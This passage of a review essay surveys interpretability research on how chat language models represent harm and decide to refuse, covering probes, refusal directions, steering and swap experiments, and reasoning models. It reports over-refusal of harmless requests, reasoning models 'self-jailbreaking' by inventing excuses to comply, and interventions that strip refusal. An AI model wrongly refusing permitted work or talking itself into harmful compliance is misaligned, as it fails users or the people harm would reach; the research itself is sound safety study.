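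This is good evidence that chat training changes more than the opening words of an answer. But producing harmful text is different from recognising a harmful request. After the researchers zeroed the parameters in Llama's chat version, its harmfulness score under attack fell from 0.55 to 0.04, but it still identified essentially every harmful request when asked. It also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%.

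The researchers also looked for the parameters behind refusing, explaining and detecting harm. These sets barely overlapped with each other or with the set for producing harmful text, and no two shared more than 3.3% of their combined parameters. Impairing detection in Qwen2.5 14B left other abilities largely intact, but in Llama 3.1 8B it also reduced quiz accuracy and coherence. Llama's ability to recognise harm seems to depend on its general command of language, as we would expect if it learned both in pretraining.

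### One concept of harm or many

A model might represent different kinds of harm, such as hate speech, fraud and weapons, separately or along a shared direction. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of 55 categories of harm in Llama 3.1 8B's chat version, then used singular value decomposition to find how many directions would account for the 55 sets of probe weights. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the weights' total squared length.

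The method makes this result easy to get even if the model has no single concept of harm. Every probe compared questions from the same harmful collection with instructions from Alpaca, so any difference in style between the two sources would appear in all 55 directions. Suppose each direction combines a shared component of length 5 with a component of length 1 specific to its category, and all these components are at right angles to each other. Each direction then has a squared length of 25 + 1 = 26, and the shared component accounts for 25/26 of it, or 96%. The analysis would find a single direction even though every category also had one of its own, and the shared component might represent style instead of harm.

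Other results in the study are also evidence against a single direction. After Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the hidden states, new probes trained on what was left were also highly accurate. When they removed the main shared direction while the model was running, it gave safe responses to 91 of 100 harmful prompts, compared with 89 before, so its refusals can't have depended on that direction alone.

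The probes may be unreliable. Each probe's training data included only 10 harmful prompts, and they averaged 65% accuracy at distinguishing HarmBench requests from school maths problems, which should be easy.

The OLMo 3 directions also appear to share a component while differing between categories. Maruyama and Pace found that the directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs stayed close together throughout training. Discrimination and hate speech were further away, and privacy was the clear outlier. Some of this arrangement already appeared in the untrained model, so part of it must come from the wording of the prompts.

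The evidence that different kinds of harm share a mechanism is stronger for producing harmful text. In the pruning study, zeroing the parameters identified from malware requests also substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even with refusal disabled. The researchers had removed prompts that belonged to both the training and test categories. The conference abstract, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, called the mechanism unified, but the later version claims only that different kinds of harm share some of it.

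Chat training may have brought the model's representations of some kinds of harm closer together. Maruyama and Pace found that the privacy and hate-speech directions moved somewhat towards the general harm direction at the supervised fine-tuning stage, though they remained distinct in the final model. A rotation of the whole space can't explain this, because it would preserve the angles between directions. The change was small and was seen in one model, but it is the best sign in the OLMo 3 data that chat training altered how the model represents particular kinds of harm.

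## Whether recognising harm and refusing are separate

A well-trained chat model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, so a probe that separates the two kinds of request may be detecting only that the model is about to refuse.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that refusal depends on one direction in the hidden states of each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Zhao, Huang and colleagues note in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that researchers have often assumed this direction represents harmfulness. If it does, anything that makes a model more likely to refuse a request should also make the model represent that request as more harmful.

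Earlier work by Zheng and colleagues gave some reason to doubt this. They put a safety prompt, a short instruction to be careful, in front of each question. Without a safety prompt, Vicuna v1.5 answered 21% of the harmful questions and refused 1% of the harmless ones. With Meta's standard safety prompt, it answered 5% of the harmful questions and refused 8% of the harmless ones. Llama-2-chat refused every harmful question even without a safety prompt, and adding Meta's raised its refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%. Safety prompts moved the models' internal representations of both kinds of question in similar directions, towards refusal, without making the two kinds noticeably easier to tell apart.

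Refusal can therefore increase without the model getting better at detecting harm. But a shift that affects every question could also mean that the model now represents all of them as more harmful. Ruling that out requires testing harmful questions that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

### Two token positions and four groups of prompts

Zhao and colleagues looked for such cases in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They compared hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the chat template. The template adds no information about what the user wants, but they had noticed that refusal depends heavily on its tokens. This suggested that the model forms its decision at those tokens.

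They sorted plainly worded requests, with no adversarial additions, into four groups: harmful requests that the model refused, harmless ones it answered, harmful ones it answered, and harmless ones it refused. The first two groups, where the model behaved as intended, served as reference clusters. For each request in the other two groups, Zhao and colleagues measured which cluster its hidden state h was closer to. One of their measures was

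s = cos(h, refused harmful cluster) − cos(h, answered harmless cluster),

which is higher when the request looks more like the harmful ones that the model refused.

| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | refused harmful | answered harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused | answered harmless | refused harmful |

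Hidden states therefore grouped by harm at the end of the request and by the model's behaviour at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens and found that the last token of the request was the only one where both mismatched groups clustered by harm in all the models.

Both tokens may carry some information about both harm and refusal, since the result shows only which of the two makes the bigger difference at each token. Suppose harm moves a hidden state by a distance a, and refusal moves it by a distance r at right angles to that. A harmful request that the model answers then lies r away from the cluster of refused harmful requests and a away from the cluster of answered harmless ones. It will be closer to the harmful cluster whenever a is greater than r, even if r is large.

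Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge another possible explanation for the pattern at the end of the template. The model may have misclassified the mismatched requests, so that a harmful request it answered is grouped with the harmless ones because it is represented as harmless by that point. The hidden states would then still be grouped by harm, according to the model's own classification.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that harmless requests the model refused overlapped with harmless requests it answered when both were projected onto the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues' result would lead us to expect the wrongly refused requests to fall among the other refusals. One possible reason for the difference is that this refusal direction came from comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, so it may have captured harm as well as refusal. Another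 is that the model may refuse harmless requests through a partly different mechanism.

Reading the harm direction at the last token of the request also has a weakness, because that token varies from prompt to prompt. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the token's identity explained the harm-direction readings in 71 of 75 runs.

### The reply inversion test

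Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. The cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, yet adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests made all three models refuse them.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) showed that directions at right angles can still affect each other when researchers intervene on them, so a low cosine does not show that two directions do separate jobs. For example, suppose one entry of a hidden state holds a harm score x, and a later layer writes max(0, x − 2) into a different entry that controls refusal. The two entries are at right angles, but raising x from 1 to 5 raises the refusal entry from 0 to 3. If models refuse because they recognise harm, we should expect this kind of influence.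 The paper also found several refusal directions that work independently of each other, so refusal may be more complex than the single-direction result suggests.

Zhao and colleagues therefore needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would produce opposite answers. In their reply inversion test, they state what the user wants to do, ask "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and tell the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that recognises harm should then reply with an agreeable word, although it would normally refuse a harmful request. The table shows the typical results for their examples of making a cake and making a bomb.

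| Change to the hidden states | Ordinary harmless request | Question about the cake | Question about the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | answers | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Add the harmfulness direction | refuses | "Certainly" | not reported |
| Subtract the harmfulness direction | not reported | not reported | "No" |
| Add the refusal direction | refuses | "No" | "No" |

The harmfulness direction makes the model refuse ordinary requests, and also makes it answer "Certainly" when asked whether a request is harmful. A change in how harmful the request seems would explain both responses, but simply making the model more negative or more agreeable would not.

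The cake example is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because the answer stays at "No", as it would if the direction had no effect. In the bomb example, adding the direction to a request that the model already classes as harmful changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction represented harm, the answer should have stayed at "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the direction makes the model produce words that express refusal, whether or not it classes the request as harmful.

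On the forum LessWrong, a commenter called jamies objected that a model that says "No" in this test is answering the question, whereas a model that refused would decline to answer it. If so, the refusal direction did not produce a refusal in the test, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all. The commenter accepted that the result for the harmfulness direction still stood.

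Zhao and colleagues replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. In their view, it triggers words such as "No" or "Sorry" depending on the context, and it is an open question whether models also represent the idea of declining to answer. If the prompt didn't ask for "Certainly" or "No", they thought the model might sometimes decline to answer and sometimes still say something close to "No".

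The objection is a good one, and the reply answers only part of it. With only two permitted answers, the test can't distinguish a direction for declining from a direction for negative words. It does show that adding the refusal direction doesn't make the model report more harm, which is enough to distinguish it from the harmfulness direction.

The test has had mixed results on newer models. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. In a second run that gave the harm direction the same length as a random control direction, adding it flipped no Llama replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore makes the causal claim only for Qwen. This doesn't directly contradict the results of Zhao and colleagues, who used earlier Llama models, but the effect may depend on the model and on how strongly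 researchers steer it.

If the two representations are separate, one should also be able to change while the other stays much the same. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the models' internal signal of harm.

### Different directions with the same effect

Steering can be misleading even when it reliably changes behaviour. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts that models decline. Some sets contained hate speech or requests for help with crime. In others, the reason to decline was something other than harm: the request was too incomplete to answer, asked for something the model couldn't do, or treated the model as a person.

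In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular, but adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. Some led the model to cite a policy, while others led it to ask for missing information or deflect the question.

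This similarity arises partly because Joad and colleagues chose a steering strength that made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts, and most directions will look alike once refusal is nearly universal. But the trade-off was also similar at lower strengths, though refusals rose somewhat more gradually for the directions from incomplete or unsupported requests.

If adding a direction found with harmful and harmless prompts makes a model refuse more often, that doesn't show that the model refuses because of its concept of harm, since adding a direction found with incomplete questions would have the same effect.

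Suppressing a direction distinguished between the kinds of refusal better than adding one did. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction they had found with harmful prompts, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the sets where harm wasn't the issue. Those refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

Joad and colleagues looked for parts that the directions share using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a few active features from a large learned set. Many features were active across several kinds of refusal, while others were specific to a topic or style. The shared features could explain why such different directions have similar effects. However, all these readings were taken just before the answer, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates. Joad and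 colleagues leave the end of the request, where harm may be clearer, to later work.

The wording of refusals gives some further evidence about what a direction encodes. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B on questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says, which it refuses for reasons unrelated to dangerous content. Adding a direction derived from harmful and normal prompts raised the rate of words about unsafe content in these refusals from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100, while random directions gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The direction must therefore encode more than an instruction to refuse. It might encode a judgment that the request is harmful, or only the stock phrases the model uses when it refuses harmful requests.

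### Why a mixed direction can mislead

A difference of means can combine a representation that affects the model's output with one that does not. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The second is 1 if the model is about to refuse and −1 if it is about to answer, and the model refuses whenever this second entry is positive. If it refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, the hidden state is (1, 1) for harmful requests and (−1, −1) for harmless ones, so the difference of means is (2, 2).

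A probe that reads only the first entry is perfectly accurate. Adding (2, 2) to a harmless request moves it to (1, 1), and the model refuses. The harm entry has no effect on the model's behaviour, even though these two results together look like strong evidence that it causes the refusal. The table shows what happens when we replace one entry of the harmless request at a time with the value from a harmful request.

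| Entry replaced | New hidden state | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (−1, −1) | answers |
| Harm only | (1, −1) | answers |
| Refusal only | (−1, 1) | refuses |
| Both | (1, 1) | refuses |

Swapping the entries separately shows which one matters. Real hidden states have no labelled entries, so researchers have to choose directions and swap the components along them.

### Swapping moral content in OLMo 3

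Reblitz-Richardson ran a swapping test of this kind on the chat version of OLMo 3 7B. It used 42 pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral status. A representative pair asks for help embezzling from an employer and for help handling the employer's money honestly. If h is the activation for one request and h′ is the activation for its partner, a partial swap gives

h + P(h′ − h),

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. Here they were up to 16 directions of moral content.

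Reblitz-Richardson then measured how far each swap moved the model along its refusal direction and along a direction for moral judgment, which separates the moments before approving and disapproving answers. The measure was

R(k) = effect of swapping k moral directions / effect of swapping everything.

If R is 0.25, for example, those k directions reproduce a quarter of the effect of the full swap.

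| Directions swapped | R for refusal | R for moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 moral direction | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 moral directions | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 moral directions | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 moral directions | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Moral judgment responded to more of the content as the slice widened. The effect on refusal levelled off after three directions, close to the 0.33 from swapping a single harm direction. Random directions had almost no effect. OLMo 3 therefore seems to use some moral information when judging right and wrong but not when deciding whether to refuse.

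The angle between the refusal and judgment directions would have been much weaker evidence. Their cosine was 0.10, but hidden states at the token just before the answer vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, so unrelated directions there can have cosines as high as 0.41 by chance.

Replication gives some support to the levelling-off for refusal. With 16 directions, R was 0.27 in the original 23 pairs and 0.20 in 19 pairs that Reblitz-Richardson added later. The contrast with judgment is less certain. The judgment figures came from pairs common to both runs, so the new pairs did not test them independently. A related estimate of the gap between judgment and refusal was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving the difference would take about 140 pairs.

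The harm direction also does not explain most of refusal. Swapping it reproduced only a third of the full effect, so much of what makes refusal differ between paired requests is still unidentified and could include differences in wording. The test also measured movement along internal directions, not changes in the model's answers. In a related test of graded intent, OLMo 3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests, which left little refusal behaviour to measure.

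All of this causal evidence comes from one model. A similar test on Llama 3.1 8B gave a different pattern, in which refusal responded to moral content about as broadly as judgment did.

A second OLMo 3 experiment measured behaviour directly. When Reblitz-Richardson suppressed the moral judgment direction, the model refused 12 of 100 harmful requests that it had previously answered, and answered none that it had previously refused. Suppressing five random directions changed none of these outcomes. Suppressing the refusal direction left accuracy on moral questions almost unchanged, at 75.0% compared with 74.2%. Moral judgment may therefore partly affect refusal without refusal affecting judgment. But it's odd that weakening moral judgment would make a model refuse more, and Reblitz-Richardson does not claim to know whether judgment affects refusal or the suppressed direction lies close to the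 mechanism for refusing.

### What counts as using a representation

To show that a model uses a representation of harm, researchers need to change that representation and as little else as possible, then check that the behaviour changes as a change in perceived harm would predict. An increase in refusals is not enough, because many directions in the model's activation space cause one. The reply inversion test is more convincing because it makes a specific prediction, that the same direction should produce refusals in one setting and "Certainly" in the other. The failed repeat on Llama 3.1 8B shows why random directions of the same length are an important control.

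Swapping has an advantage over adding a direction because both values come from real requests and researchers don't have to choose a strength. It can still create combinations that the model would never produce on its own. Matched pairs reduce this problem by keeping the rest of the request similar.

A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. A model may hold several copies of the same information, so changing one copy can leave its behaviour intact even if it normally uses all of them. This could explain why Llama 3.1 8B responded safely about as often after Shah and colleagues removed its main shared harm direction as it did before.

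By this standard, Zhao and colleagues have good evidence that the chat models they tested use a representation of harm when asked about harm, and that changing this representation can make them refuse. The evidence that the representation causes refusals of ordinary harmful requests is less complete. Making a harmless request seem harmful shows that the representation can cause refusal, but not how much refusal normally depends on it.

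To find out where this representation came from, researchers could compute the harmfulness direction in a base model, add it to the chat version and repeat the reply inversion test. If the answers flipped from "No" to "Certainly", the chat model would be using something learned during pretraining.

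## How model families and sizes differ

Two models can detect harmful requests equally well and still differ in how many they answer. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from a model's hidden states whether a prompt was harmless, harmful and plainly worded, or adversarial. By layer 5, a linear classifier was 99.3% accurate on Llama-2-7b-chat and 99.1% on Vicuna-7b-v1.5. Yet Llama-2-chat answered none of the plainly worded harmful requests, while Vicuna answered 11.4%. The two models are the same size and share a base model, so the difference in behaviour must come from their chat training.

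### From early detection to middle-layer words

Zhou and colleagues argue that chat training links harm to refusal in the middle layers, and that the link is stronger in some models than in others. They looked for this link with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to earlier layers. That step converts a hidden state into a score for each word in the vocabulary, so the result is roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

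The first few layers gave meaningless output. In Llama-2-7b-chat, recognisable words appeared from about layer 16 of 32. Harmless requests produced words such as "sure" and "steps", and harmful ones produced words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "illegal". The base models did not show this difference. In the Llama 2 base model, both kinds of request produced similar words, such as "answer" or the Italian "quelle".

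Zhou and colleagues describe these words as positive and negative emotions, but most of them are words that open an answer or a refusal. The lens may therefore show the model beginning to form a refusal, which tells us little about how it represents harm. The lens can also miss information that has no obvious counterpart in the vocabulary. Classifiers could sort the base models' hidden states with over 95% accuracy, even though the lens showed no difference between them.

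### The consistency score

To compare models, Zhou and colleagues measured how similar the middle-layer words were across harmful requests. At a given layer, they took the k highest-scoring words for each of N requests and counted the number of requests, f(t), for which each word t appeared. If T is the set of the k most frequent words, the consistency score is

C = (1/k) · Σ f(t)/N, summed over the words t in T.

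They used k = 5. The invented example below uses k = 2 and four harmful requests.

| Harmful request | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sorry, cannot | answer, list | sure, steps |
| 2 | sorry, illegal | answer, sorry | sure, steps |
| 3 | sorry, cannot | sure, steps | sure, steps |
| 4 | cannot, answer | cannot, illegal | sure, steps |
| Consistency | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.0 |

In model A, "sorry" and "cannot" each appear for three of the four requests, so C = ½ × (3/4 + 3/4) = 0.75. Model C has a perfect score even though it seems about to answer every harmful request, because the formula doesn't depend on what the words mean. In practice, when Zhou and colleagues pushed a model's middle layers towards answering, its words became affirmative and very consistent.

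The next table gives their results for real models, with consistency averaged over eight middle layers. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10 and was instructed to give a 10 whenever the model started to respond to the request, even if the answer was cut off. Only a 10 counted as answering the request.

| Chat model | Consistency | Plainly harmful requests answered | Adversarial prompts answered |
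|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.66 | 0% | 5% |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 0.81 | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.54 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 0.25 | 11.4% | 65% |
| Vicuna v1.5 13B | 0.36 | 4.6% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.41 | 38.7% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.48 | 7.3% | 68% |

Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of −0.516 between consistency and the share of plainly harmful requests answered, and −0.810 for adversarial prompts. Both estimates are imprecise because they come from only seven models. Even if the models were independent, the 95% intervals would be about −0.91 to 0.39 for plainly harmful requests and −0.97 to −0.15 for adversarial prompts.

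The seven models are far from independent, since three are Meta's chat models, two are Vicunas and two are Mistrals. The stronger correlation comes almost entirely from the gap between Meta's models and the rest. Among the other four, more consistent models answered slightly more of the adversarial prompts. The weaker correlation depends heavily on Mistral v0.1, which was more consistent than either Vicuna but answered far more harmful requests. Without that model, the correlation would be about −0.84.

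The gap between Llama-2-chat and Vicuna fits their training, since only Llama-2-chat had a dedicated safety stage. Such a stage would plausibly produce a more uniform response to harmful requests than training on copied ChatGPT conversations does. But this is an inference, because Zhou and colleagues did not vary the training, and the two models were trained differently in many ways besides their safety data.

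### Refusal rates also reflect policy

How often a model refuses depends on what the test counts as harmful. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, gave 56 models 440 potentially unsafe instructions, ten from each of 44 categories. Vicuna-7b-v1.5 complied with 35% of them, three times the rate that Zhou and colleagues measured, and Mistral 7B v0.2 complied with 67%. Most models freely gave legal advice, one of the categories, but nearly always refused to help with harassment and sexual crimes.

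Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model complied with 12% of the instructions, and the Llama 3 version complied with 35%. Xie and colleagues suggest that such changes may reflect developers' shifting priorities. A rise in compliance therefore may not mean that a model has become worse at recognising harm.

A model that rarely complies with harmful requests may still distinguish them poorly from harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) across 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. The models wrongly refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless requests, while several complied with almost no harmful ones. The clustering of compliance rates near zero would weaken any correlation, but it also shows that models with similar compliance rates can have very different thresholds for refusing.

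### What size changes

Model size makes little difference to how accurately a probe detects harm on data like its training data. In Zhou and colleagues' three-way test, accuracy at layer 5 was 99.3% for Llama-2-chat 7B and 99.8% for both the 13B and 70B versions. For Llama 3, it was 99.3% at 8B and 97.1% at 70B. However, layer 5 is relatively early in the 70B model, which has 80 layers compared with the 8B model's 32, and probe accuracy was still rising at that point. *False Sense of Security* showed that larger models did not help probes transfer to new datasets.

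Behaviour changed more between 7B and 13B. Vicuna answered 11.4% of plainly harmful requests at 7B and 4.6% at 13B, and its consistency score rose. Llama-2-chat also became more consistent, but it already refused all of these requests at 7B, so its refusal rate could not rise. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Llama 3 complied with more instructions on SORRY-Bench at the larger size, 35% at 70B compared with 22% at 8B.

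Studies of adversarial prompts disagree about size:

- *HarmBench* (2024), which tested 33 models, found no correlation between size and robustness within six families ranging from 7B to 70B. The families themselves differed widely, which the paper attributes to training data and methods.
- *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models were more robust. Its explanation is that larger models learn more from each example during safety training. Among models without safety training, greater size did not reliably help.
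- *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that among small models, the larger ones were more vulnerable to some adversarial prompts written in ordinary language, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.50 between size and attack success. They may simply be better at understanding such prompts.

These results can all be true if larger models learn more from safety training but are also better at following cleverly worded requests. The net effect of size would then depend on how much safety training the model had and on the kind of prompt.

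A study outside safety also found that family mattered more than size. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how 15 models answered moral questions while playing different characters. The most robust model scored about 33 times higher than the least robust. Family explained nearly all the variation in robustness, and size explained none. Susceptibility to the characters varied much less and showed no family pattern. The study infers from this pattern that robustness comes from chat training and susceptibility from pretraining, but it did not compare models before and after chat training.

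Size seems to affect how models organise the ability to produce harmful text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* repeated its pruning test on four sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model. At 1.5B, the researchers could not remove harmful output without also damaging general ability. At 7B they could separate the two, but only with significant losses, and the separation was cleanest at 14B and 32B. Llorente-Saguer's tests showed that a probe can detect harm in models of around 1B, so this change probably has little to do with recognising harmful requests.

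### What refusal responds to in four models

Families may also differ in which information refusal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson extended the OLMo 3 swapping test to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the effect of each partial swap as a share of the full swap's effect.

| Chat model | Effect on refusal: harm direction only | Effect on refusal: moral directions | Effect on moral judgment: moral directions |
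|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.54 | about 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

In OLMo 3, the moral directions affected refusal no more than a single harm direction did. In Llama, they affected refusal about as much as they affected moral judgment, and much more than the harm direction did. Suppressing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, whereas suppressing random directions left it at about 75%. Suppressing OLMo 3's refusal direction barely changed its accuracy.

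Qwen's refusals responded to more than the harm direction, but it is unclear whether they responded as broadly as its judgments did or somewhat less. With only 19 pairs of requests, the gap between refusal and judgment had a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.25.

The fourth model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Its refusal direction, measured within its written reasoning, had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the direction for moral content unrelated to harm. This suggests that its refusals depend on harm, but the evidence is correlational because Reblitz-Richardson did not run the swapping test on this model. At the end of the request, the refusal and harm directions had a cosine similarity of 0.977, but they came from overlapping sets of prompts, so they would have looked similar anyway.

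Refusal also seems to be determined at different layers in different models. In Llama, swapping out harmful content had a coherent effect in earlier layers but not at layer 16, which suggests that refusal had already been determined by then. In OLMo 3 and Qwen, the swap still had an effect at the layers where Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal. He suggests that refusal may be determined earlier in models whose refusals draw on more moral content, but only three models have clear enough results to compare.

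We can't attribute these differences to family alone, because the models also differ in size, tokenizer, type of training and how often they refuse. OLMo 3 declined only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a test of graded intent, while Llama declined nine out of ten in a baseline test. Using layer 12 for Llama may also have affected its result.

The separation between the harm and refusal directions looks more general. Chua and colleagues found in five model families that the similarity between the two directions changes with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions diverged most in the late layers.

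### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, so its decision to refuse can form after it has read the request. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2026), Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi tested how much the chain of thought affects refusal. They generated five chains for each of 2,446 prompts and five answers from each chain, then scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

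If the reasoning affects the outcome, answers that follow the same chain of reasoning should vary less than answers to the same prompt in general. Suppose a prompt has two chains, and answers from one always score 0 while answers from the other always score 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each chain. The table gives the average standard deviations for the four models tested.

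| Reasoning model | Main source of its reasoning | Across all answers | Within one chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1's output | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1's output | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | a larger Qwen3 model | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | reinforcement learning, with explicit safety training | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this drop would occur even if the reasoning made no difference, because five responses tend to show less spread than 25. For a prompt that the model answers half the time, the smaller sample alone would reduce the figure from about 0.49 to 0.43, and the relative reduction is larger when one outcome is rare.

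Individual prompts provide better evidence. In both R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 prompts where some chains of thought almost always led to refusal and others almost always led to compliance. If each answer were an independent coin toss, only about one prompt in a million would have unanimous answers within every one of its five chains.

In the Llama model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome. For one harmful request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 runs each. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in the Qwen model. The two have different base models but learned to reason from the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so the teacher may matter more here than the family. GPT-OSS-20B reached its outcome more gradually as it reasoned. This might be because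 its safety training taught it to reason about safety policies, or because it is larger.

A single refusal direction also accounts for less of the refusal behavior in these models. Suppressing it increased compliance with harmful requests in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%.

Models may also detect harm while reasoning and then comply. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) used a linear probe to predict the chance of refusal at each token. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, this score rose during reasoning to a level similar to that of well-aligned models, then dropped sharply at the template tokens that end the reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

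The earlier high score may not represent an intention to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refused AdvBench requests and ordinary conversations, which differ in harmfulness and wording as well as in the model's response. The probe may have detected harm throughout the reasoning and the model's decision only at the end.

Training on harmless reasoning tasks can weaken refusal even when the model still recognises harm. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied models from several families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, that had been further trained on subjects such as mathematics and code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT requests, while the reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. When asked directly, the reasoning versions still labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. However, all of those requests were harmful, so a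 model that labelled every request unsafe would have scored 100%.

In many of the failures, the model's reasoning included an excuse for complying, such as assuming that the user had a legitimate purpose. Yong and Bach followed one such chain of thought in s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, and found that the model's internal measure of perceived harm fell as the excuses accumulated. Strengthening that signal after an excuse could make the model refuse again. Yin and colleagues instead found that the refusal score stayed high until the reasoning ended. The two studies used different models and different directions. Running both measurements on the same chains of thought would show whether perceived harm can fade while the refusal score stays high.

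## What happens to the harm signal when refusal fails

When a chat model answers a harmful request, either its hidden states did not represent the harm or they did and the model answered anyway. The answer can look the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the hidden states. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that Vicuna's harm direction still classified requests with over 90% accuracy under two kinds of adversarial prompt. Later studies cover more kinds of attack and more models, and their results vary more.

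### A separate class for adversarial prompts

Zhou and colleagues similarly infer that attacks rarely cause a model's early layers to misclassify a request, and instead break the link between that early classification and refusal. By layer 5, their three-way classifiers could almost always tell adversarial prompts from harmless and plainly harmful ones. Of their three attack methods, two searched automatically for effective wording and the third set the request inside a story.

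A classifier can score highly on this task even if the model doesn't represent adversarial prompts as harmful. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, one that rises with harm and one that rises with unusual formatting. Harmless prompts sit at (0, 0), plainly harmful ones at (1, 0) and adversarial ones at (0, 1). A classifier can separate the three groups perfectly, even though the harm entry is 0 for both harmless and adversarial prompts.

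The real classifiers probably also relied heavily on format. After a single layer of each of the ten chat models, the small neural network already sorted the three classes with at least 97% accuracy. Adversarial prompts are usually longer and stranger than ordinary requests, so they would be easy to identify that early.

There is better evidence that attacks disturb the middle layers. Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to show that adversarial prompts made Vicuna's middle layers produce words such as "Sure" and "Step" instead of words that open a refusal. They also imitated this disturbance by replacing a middle-layer state in plainly harmful requests with one from a harmless request. Vicuna 7B then answered 79% of the harmful requests, up from 11%. Llama 3 8B answered 24%, up from almost none, and Llama-2-chat 7B answered only 2%.

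Disturbing the middle layers can therefore be enough to make some models comply. But the replacement state came from a harmless request that the model was about to answer, so swapping it in removed signs of both harm and refusal, and the experiment doesn't show which loss made the models comply.

Testing whether harm is still readable in a disguised request requires harmless requests in the same disguise. *Align in Depth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewrote AdvBench requests to remove the harm while keeping most of the wording and structure, then disguised both versions in two ways, one of them as computer code. Linear probes on the last prompt token of Llama 3 8B's chat version separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly when the requests were undisguised. When they were disguised, accuracy fell to about 80% and the error rate rose tenfold.

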